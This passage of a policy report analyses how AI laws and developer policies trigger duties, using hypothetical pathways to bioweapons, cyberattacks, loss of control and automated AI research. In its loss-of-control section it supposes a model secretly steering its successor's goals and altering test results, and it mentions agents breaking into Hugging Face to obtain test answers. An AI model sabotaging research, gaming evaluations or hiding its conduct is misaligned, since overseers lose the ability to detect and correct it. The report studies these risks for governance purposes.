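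For half of those incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either filing. Companies had disclosed the risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They already had a duty to disclose risks, but were much more likely to mention harms that lead to recalls, fines or lawsuits. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. The databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and the study leaves out private ones, which at the time included OpenAI.

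## Test three: catastrophes that have not happened

California's legislators wrote SB 53 for disasters that kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars of property. Most of the incidents examined so far were of other kinds, so they are a weak test of whether the law serves its main purpose. Four hypothetical pathways to such disasters make a better test. For each pathway, we ask at which step each trigger would first fire and whether anyone could still change the outcome by then.

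### A biological weapon made with a model's help

Suppose events run as follows:

1. A developer plans and trains a general-purpose model above 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Its staff test the model and find that it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make and use a known pathogen.
3. The developer releases the model behind safeguards.
4. Someone gets past the safeguards and relies on the model's help for several months.
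5. That person releases the pathogen, and people fall ill.
6. Investigators connect the outbreak to the model.

The compute trigger fires at step 1. This time the duty covers the relevant danger, because SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address help with biological weapons. Whether the framework helps depends on step 2, where the developer's own capability trigger should fire. At the equivalent threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers and rewards outsiders who find ways around them. It can exempt trusted users from the classifiers, so a vaccine laboratory could still get answers that would be blocked for others.

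A use trigger would not restrain the person at step 4, who is already committing a serious crime. SB 53's harm trigger would probably fire only at step 6, when the developer learns that its model was involved.

If the model at step 1 needed only 3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as DeepSeek's R1, no compute trigger would fire, and a capability trigger would apply only if the developer had chosen to adopt one. The European Commission could designate the model, but only if somebody had noticed the danger first.

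Sceptics can point to the Hong et al. trial, in which AI gave novices no significant help with the core laboratory tasks. If that also holds for newer models, safeguards aimed at novices mostly inconvenience legitimate researchers. Anthropic's higher threshold is less exposed to this objection because it concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The threshold also doesn't rise as strong AI becomes common, because Anthropic compares what the team could do using the model with what it could do under a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI of 2023.

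### A cyberattack with a model anyone can download

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, chose a moving baseline for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run it without anyone monitoring its use.

Moonshot's own tests had shown the model's hacking ability rising throughout the later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The ability came from security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gave each model three attempts to turn a flaw into a working attack. Constantin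 (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |

The cuts undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still very capable at hacking, and an attacker could try to retrain it on the missing material.

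An attack on critical infrastructure using such a model might go like this:

| Step | Which trigger could first fire |
|---|---|
| 1. A foreign developer trains the model | Compute, if the run is large enough and a government can enforce the duty |
| 2. The developer measures the model's hacking skill | Capability, if the developer or a regulator has set a threshold |
| 3. The developer publishes the weights | No new trigger, but this is the last chance for a duty on the developer to prevent the attack |
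| 4. A gang downloads the model, retrains it and runs it on its own computers | Use, in theory, but the gang would ignore the duty |
| 5. The gang cuts off a region's electricity | Harm, under the EU's definition; probably not under SB 53, because people directed the attack |

Even in the EU, the harm trigger would be weak, because Moonshot might never learn that it had anything to report. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for signs of the attack, but Moonshot would have no records from a copy on the gang's computers.

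Moonshot has not disclosed K3.1 Pro's training compute, so it is unclear which compute thresholds the model crossed. K3 is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion total parameters. If its active share matches that of DeepSeek's V3, about 5.5 percent, K3 has roughly 1.5×10¹¹ active parameters. By the rule of thumb, it would then pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 11 trillion training tokens, fewer than V3 used. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 108 trillion tokens, or a great deal of reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably above the European threshold and may be below the American one.

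The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, and its exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. Moonshot offers the model through its own apps and a paid service for programmers, so it has European business to lose if it ignores the Commission. A developer that only posted model files online would have much less to lose. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on location either, but California would need some legal connection to a company in Beijing, and nobody has tested how far the state's authority extends.

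American export controls on chips work differently. The duty falls on the seller, so they can affect a laboratory that ignores American law. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, the controls did not stop Moonshot from getting them.

The only trigger known to have changed K3.1 Pro was one Moonshot imposed on itself. The company says it doesn't want open models to push hacking ability past its current limits, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule loosens every time a closed model improves. It also ignores safeguards. A closed model that scores 90 percent but runs behind classifiers and monitoring may be less useful to a criminal than an open one that scores 81 percent.

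Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Holding back K3.1 Pro might have achieved little while DeepSeek's higher-scoring model was available. That is a fair objection to a duty on one company, but if every developer relied on it, no one would ever hold a model back. A rule on open weights would have to bind at least the few laboratories that publish the strongest ones, and several of those laboratories are in China.

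### Loss of control inside the developer

The hypothetical laboratory described earlier has no revenue and a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations. In February, its staff let the model edit the company's code and run experiments. By April, the model is doing much of the work on its successor. In May, without anyone intending it, the model starts steering that work so that the successor will share its goals, and it alters the test results that would reveal this. The successor goes on sale in September.

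The compute trigger applies to the laboratory before it trains the first model, but SB 53's heavier duties do not apply because the laboratory has no revenue. Anthropic's June framework would cover the laboratory because of its spending and would require it to publish risk reports that include any internal model substantially riskier than its public ones.

A capability trigger could fire in February if the laboratory had a threshold like the one Anthropic sets for AI systems in "high-stakes settings". That threshold is partly a use trigger, because it depends on what a system can do, what it can reach and how heavily people rely on it. It is enough that the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely, and nobody has to show that it has bad intentions. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this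 kind than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the example, the analysis could come out in March, two months before the sabotage.

The harm trigger might never fire. The sabotage in May injures no one, so SB 53's clause on loss of control does not apply. The clause on deception could apply, but only if the staff discovered the altered results. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement for loss of control, but the developer would still have to notice the sabotage before it could report it.

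This pathway is more speculative than the previous two. No published incident shows a model carrying out a hidden plan over several months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get answers to a test, and they left plenty of traces. Successful quiet sabotage would leave no public record, but if that explains away the lack of incidents, no evidence could count against the fear of sabotage, which makes it a poor basis for an expensive rule.

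Anthropic's recommendations to the industry offer a partial answer. While sabotage is only plausible, a developer would have to argue that its systems could not cause a catastrophe, and could do so mainly by showing that they lack the ability. Monitoring, controls on the model's access, and evidence about its tendency to deceive would come later, as the risk became harder to rule out. At first, the duty would require little more than a written explanation of why the danger was not yet real.

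### AI research that outruns oversight

In the fourth pathway, AI systems write more of a developer's code and run more of its experiments, so each new model arrives sooner. Safety staff who test at the old speed fall behind and hand more of the testing to AI, until eventually nobody can check the work. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" in this way. Nobody breaks a rule in this pathway, and no single event marks its beginning.

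A compute trigger would fire for each large model but would not measure how fast the models improve. Neither a use trigger nor a harm trigger would fire, because AI research is not a listed high-risk use and faster progress alone injures no one. In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues say that California will still need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Anthropic's June framework named automated research as one of four main risks, but the draft bill that leaked in October allowed a court to block a model only over the other three.

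The clearest trigger for this pathway is therefore the AI-research threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is voluntary. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

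In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a developer normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers. She estimates the necessary acceleration in algorithmic progress at two to three times, allowing for some uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it must increase by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster,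 which raises her rough estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve. If Cotra is right, a trigger set at doubled progress fires only after a much larger change in how the company works.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's benchmark-based estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true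 figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). However, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. It is also unclear how well results on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

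The order of events shows how hard it was to say when the threshold had been reached:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | METR agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research is very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| August | Anthropic reports publicly that its progress has accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
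| 2 November | Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

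METR (2026) objected in May that Anthropic's case overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The August report addressed acceleration, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just under 2. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

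### What a forecast can do as a trigger

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the advantage of a trigger based on forecasts. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. If a developer needs nine months to build the security that a threshold requires, and waits for proof that progress has doubled, the nine months without that security will contain 18 months of progress at the old rate. A forecast made nine months earlier would let the developer finish the security in time.

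The same feature makes the trigger hard to check. In its November statement, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic's August figures used past data, so METR could recalculate them and show that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, but readers cannot do this for the November statement.

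The word "expect" also gives the company a lot of freedom over timing. Anthropic could probably have justified the same declaration in August, or put it off until the new year. An early declaration invites scrutiny, but a company about to sell shares may not mind telling investors that its research is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI research the core of the business plan. The public learned of the decision from that document, which was written for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

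It is also unclear which obligations the declaration triggered. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports on this work, subject to outside review. But elsewhere, the policy guarantees review of a heavily redacted report only if a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not. The declaration was based on a future model, so it may not trigger that guarantee.

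A second commitment depends on two forecasts. Anthropic promises to delay development if it is about to have a model that crosses the threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. This commitment is unlikely to apply while several companies have similar capabilities.

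A rule against letting an AI system design and build its successors entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight, might be more useful because it would not require anyone to estimate a rate of progress. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing, Anthropic has no plans to let Claude do this, even if it becomes feasible, and is considering a policy change to preserve human control.

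Governments face the same choice about forecasts, except that officials can force others to act on theirs. Under one option in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. One listed violation is a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. A forecast could still trigger a penalty, but it would have to come from outside the agency.

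### If the catastrophe never comes

Suppose a safety duty costs developers $500 million a year and would prevent one in ten disasters of a certain kind, each costing $1 trillion. If the chance of such a disaster is 2 percent a year, the duty is worth 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the duty is worth $10 million a year, one-fiftieth of its cost. The duty breaks even at a chance of 0.5 percent. We can't use incident databases to work out whether the real chance is above or below that, because no such disaster has happened.

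Sceptics conclude that legislators should wait for evidence. The usual reply is that legislators can repeal a pointless duty and lose only the money spent on it, but no one can reverse a pandemic or recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Three years of the duty would cost $1.5 billion, which may be a reasonable price for keeping the option to act while the evidence comes in.

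This reply is strong for open weights, where a single irreversible step is easy to identify, but it has limits. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, so repeal may be harder than it sounds. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a useful drug arrives. Anyone can invent an irreversible catastrophe, so justifying a trigger also requires some evidence that the route to the catastrophe is real.

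That evidence differs considerably between the pathways. There are already measurements of hacking skill in downloadable models and of faster research at one company, though neither proves that a catastrophe will follow. Evidence on biological weapons is mixed, and evidence of long-running sabotage by a model is thin. The case for burdensome restrictions is therefore strongest for open models that are skilled at hacking. For the other pathways, lighter duties to test, keep records and admit outside reviewers would be easier to defend, because they would also show whether the danger was growing. Anthropic allows for this in its policy, noting that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

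A duty based on a forecast also needs a way to end. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless officials justified them again. Anthropic's policy has no rule for deciding that a threshold it treated as met because of a forecast is no longer met. If the predicted acceleration doesn't arrive, the company will have to decide for itself when to abandon the forecast.

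## How fast each trigger adapts to new capabilities

A compute trigger fires earliest of the four, before training begins, but that doesn't mean the rule can be revised quickly. The 10²⁶-operation threshold in the US state laws is the figure from President Biden's October 2023 order, and developers now get much more capability out of 10²⁶ operations than they did then.

### Why a fixed compute threshold goes stale

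Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less training compute each year, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ after log 10 ÷ log r years. That is about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold each year, or about 4.4 years if it halves every 16 months.

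The 16-month figure comes from Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a think tank's commentary on SB 53 that gives no source for it. Recent estimates are much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

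where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. In three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, a developer could therefore let ln(compute) fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means using about a sixth as much compute. The weak point is k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one.

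Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives a newer best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and few benchmarks allow comparisons over long periods because most become too easy within a year or two.

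The highest serious estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of advanced AI. It considers only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, so it measures how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls. That is close to what a regulator needs to know, but the result depends on subjective weights for the different levels. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold across such studies.

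| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁶ ability needs 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Low end in *The Closing Window* | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

By early December 2026, about 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at signing would need about 2.8×10²⁵ at the threefold annual rate. At the tenfold rate it would need about 7×10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The compute needed may since have begun to fall faster, if METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

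Lowering the compute threshold eventually stops helping. *The Closing Window* points out that dangerous models would at some point need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, regulating by compute would be hopeless.

The compute needed for a given ability may not fall steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that language models use today, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in larger runs, so much of the measured progress may have come from the rapid growth of training runs. If so, the compute needed for an ability may fall in a few large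 steps at unpredictable times. Ho takes the argument seriously but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolated to 10²³. The paper also left out gains from better data and post-training.

People who agree that a compute threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. To cover every model with some fixed dangerous ability, legislators would have to keep lowering it as the compute needed for that ability falls. To cover only the frontier, they would have to keep raising it, because the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth continues for two years and the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.1×10²⁵ to follow the danger, or rise to about 1.6×10²⁷ to follow the frontier. These are almost 150 times apart, so no single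 number can serve both purposes. France and Germany want the European threshold raised to follow the frontier. California's legislators also chose the frontier, but they acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require "additional legislation".

### Computation spent on answers

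Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation when it answers, which is called inference scaling. The model might reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Samar Ansari, compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked Biden order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference compute. SB 53, which the paper leaves out, doesn't either.

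A model below the threshold can therefore become as capable as one above it without any trigger firing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies the main limit on this, which is that many current techniques stop helping after a certain point. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it, and getting past such a plateau takes research. The paper suggests a two-part threshold that would cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and any model above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training lets it benefit from long reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 would have met the second condition, but so would many weaker reasoning models, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

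Another proposal, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is to convert unusually heavy inference into equivalent training compute. By its rough conversion, a thousandfold excess in inference equals about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2×10²⁴ FLOP and run at a thousand times the normal level would count as 2×10²⁶, which is over California's threshold. The paper notes that the expense of heavy inference limits how much of it developers will use. This holds for a service with millions of users. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a thousandfold increase raises the price to $10, which few chatbot companies could afford but someone who needs only five good answers about attacking a power grid could.

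Any rule about inference compute must also define the unit it counts. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several parties can run a model in parallel, and that one agent can save partial results for another to use later. A regulator could count the 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as one run or as 700, and the compute counted per run would differ enormously. Agents that keep learning while they work also make it hard to separate inference from training.

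The alternative is to regulate how companies run their models, for example by requiring them to monitor what agents do. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms of this general kind and judged that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use, but that none would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

### Testing and the pace of releases

Algorithmic progress does not make a capability trigger outdated the way it does a compute trigger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen crosses the threshold whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Capability triggers are delayed by testing instead. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first doubts about Astra to a formal judgement. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as the two leading models. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and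 Fable 5.2, according to its *Our latest work*. At that pace, a 25-day assessment takes up about two-fifths of the time before the next version.

SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model. But the developer has to review its safety framework, which contains the thresholds, only once a year. If new versions kept arriving every two months, six could come out under the same thresholds. Developers may revise sooner, and then have 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. So a company's own thresholds are the quickest to revise. The company can also loosen them quickly, and Anthropic's critics might cite its "clarification" of the higher biology threshold in May as an example.

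The schedule is looser for models that only staff use. The state gets only the confidential quarterly summaries, and the developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" for those. If engineers start using a new model on 2 January and the next summary is due on 31 March, the state could hear nothing about the model for three months, and by then the engineers might have used it to build its successor. A review should come before "extensive" internal use, but ordinary use can begin while staff are still testing the model.

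One developer's findings can warn of similar abilities in other developers' models. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, and the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 points a year, which puts them within roughly four months of one another. If a regulator learns that one company's model has a dangerous new ability, the regulator may have about four months before several rivals' models have it too.

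### The EU's delay and the list of uses

A use trigger applies as soon as someone puts a model to a listed use, however new the model is and however it was trained. In Europe, the delay is in when the rules take effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The stated reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without standards, companies would have had to spend heavily on compliance while guessing what it required.

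Systems already on the market get even more time, because the rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A firm that sells its first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same tool without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An old benefits-scoring tool like the Dutch one could therefore remain outside the rules for more than three years from now.

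Under RGPD's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to an area already on the list and its risk is "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the uses already there. The Commission could probably add weapons detectors in schools, because education is a listed area. Companion chatbots for teenagers don't fit any of the areas well, so covering them as high-risk would probably take new legislation. The power to amend the list is also in the part of the Act that the EU postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives it the same start date, December 2027.

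### When harm starts the clock

A definition based on death or injury hardly goes out of date, because it doesn't depend on how the model works. But the reporting period starts late, because SB 53 counts its 15 days from "discovering" the incident. At OpenAI, ten weeks passed between the agents' first message to one another and the day staff understood what they were dealing with. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved only 12 days after that.

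The wording also gives developers an incentive to monitor less, because a company that monitors little will discover few incidents. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but the law sets no minimum standard for doing so.

Legislators would learn from incidents even more slowly, because they will receive the state's anonymized summary only once a year. They might not read about a February incident until the following January. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass on individual reports earlier but don't have to.

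### Who can change the rule

| Rule | Who can change the trigger | Time or limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | About a year, if the bill moves as fast as SB 53 did |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal officials, for the compute threshold | They could only raise it |
| EU compute threshold and high-risk uses | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up to six months for objections |
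| EU bans and high-risk areas | Parliament and the Council | About eight months for the 2026 amendment |
| A developer's own framework | The developer | Immediately |

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions by regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version replaced this power with recommendations to the legislature. The Department of Technology must make them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to taking effect. If legislators acted on the first recommendations at the same speed, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the threshold's compute figure would by then be ten times too high. Reason Foundation doubts that the department will be able to persuade the legislature.

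The department must consider how early, simply and verifiably a developer can determine whether the law covers it. Compute meets these criteria well and capability tests meet them poorly, so the department will probably recommend changing the compute threshold but keeping compute as the trigger. Its yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face attack. Legislators can still change that definition, but no agency has a duty to remind them.

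Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it. If a dangerous ability became available at 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would have to extend the rule to cover it, because the bill would also stop states from acting.

The EU has the fastest formal procedure of the three for changing a compute threshold. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. Yet the threshold still appears to be 10²⁵, more than 16 months after Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was planning an update. At the tenfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability would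 have fallen about twentyfold in that time.

The full legislative route took only half as long. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026. A small staff may be part of what holds the Commission back, as its legal powers don't seem to be the obstacle. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its new powers began.

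### Quick revision and legal certainty

Companies can reasonably object to thresholds that move often. Suppose a developer starts a four-month training run of 6×10²⁵ FLOP in January, below the 10²⁶ threshold, and in March the government lowers the threshold to 3×10²⁵. The developer now owes assessments and security measures that it needed to plan before the run started. It might have chosen a smaller run if it had known.

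Legislators can largely solve this by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after a notice period. With six months' notice, the threshold would be out of date by a factor of about 1.7 at the threefold rate and 3.2 at the tenfold rate, which is small compared with the error from leaving it unchanged for years.

An automatic schedule that lowered the threshold by a set factor every year would give companies even more certainty, but nobody knows the right factor. Over three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to 1.25×10²⁵ at the low end of Ho's range and to 8×10²⁰ at the high end. A single A100 chip could do the latter amount of computation in about four weeks, so a schedule based on the high estimate would cover hobbyists. One based on the low estimate could miss models as capable as today's best.

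A yearly decision by officials who look at current data seems better than a formula, and some of that data could come quickly. Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale on simulated data to see whether it would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where the pace had not changed. A signal that unreliable should prompt officials to review a threshold but should not change it automatically.

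Making the rules quicker to change would not necessarily make them stricter. The most extensive revision of the AI Act so far postponed its high-risk duties, though it also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If California had kept the attorney general's power to change the 10²⁶ threshold, a future attorney general could have raised it as easily as lowered it. The FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule at least assures small developers that officials cannot bring them into scope by changing the number. But the rule also prevents officials from lowering the threshold, which they would need to do to keep covering the same danger as algorithms improve.

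## How each trigger can be evaded

Revising a threshold does not stop a company from arranging its affairs to stay outside it. Evasion here means escaping an obligation while still posing the danger it was meant to address, and outsiders can easily confuse this with honest change. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the compute to save money, and so drops below California's threshold, it has not evaded the rule. The public nevertheless faces the same risk as if the developer had intended to avoid the threshold. DeepSeek had strong reasons to train R1 cheaply regardless of any threshold.

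To tell evasion from real gains in efficiency, officials need to know whether the company would have made the same choice without the rule. If developers have become more efficient, the threshold is out of date and officials should change it, but if they have found a way around it, officials need to close the gap and perhaps penalise someone. But the evidence is usually in a company's internal messages and planning documents, which outsiders can't read.

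### Staying under a compute threshold

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions critics who worry that companies will stop training just short of 10²⁶ FLOP, or organise themselves to keep their revenue below $500 million. No documented case of either has come to light.

How much capability a company loses by staying under the threshold depends on how large a run it wanted. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, cutting a run from 10²⁶ to 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP would lower a model's capability by about 0.009 points, which the frontier gains in six days. A company that wanted a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would lose about 0.4 points, or more than eight months of progress. A developer near the threshold might therefore accept the loss, but the leading companies, which California most wanted to cover, would not.

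If developers were keeping training compute just below the threshold, a list of models by compute would show a cluster there. Nobody can draw up that list, because few developers disclose the figure. Brookings wrote that no existing model had reached 10²⁶ operations and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That was doubtful even then, and an October 2026 report put the leading models at around 10²⁷. With public estimates this far apart, no outsider will notice a model at 95 percent of the threshold. Cloud companies' records of chip use would help identify such models, but not those trained in a developer's own data centres.

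Disputed counting is even harder to detect. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could report 8×10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 1.04×10²⁵. A company that settles every doubtful question in its own favour looks much like one that is honestly unsure. The Commission's requirement to record assumptions at least lets an inspector check whether they all favour the company.

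Distillation can reduce the count much further. A large model, the teacher, writes answers to a great many questions, and a smaller model, the student, trains to reproduce them. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of the compute. Suppose the teacher has 3×10¹¹ active parameters and took 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train:

| Step | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The teacher writes 10¹³ tokens, using forward passes only | 2 × 3×10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6×10²⁴ |
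| A student with 3×10¹⁰ active parameters trains on them | 6 × 3×10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1.8×10²⁴ |
| Total for the student | 7.8×10²⁴ |

The student model stays below the European threshold because the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, though it counts the compute used to generate the student's training text.

A company that distils its own model gains little in California, because training the teacher model already made it a frontier developer. It avoids only the duties attached to each new frontier model, such as a transparency report. A company that distils somebody else's model may never train anything above the threshold, and so may have no obligations. The teacher's owner might notice a customer sending millions of systematic questions, but a regulator would see only a small model that performs unusually well.

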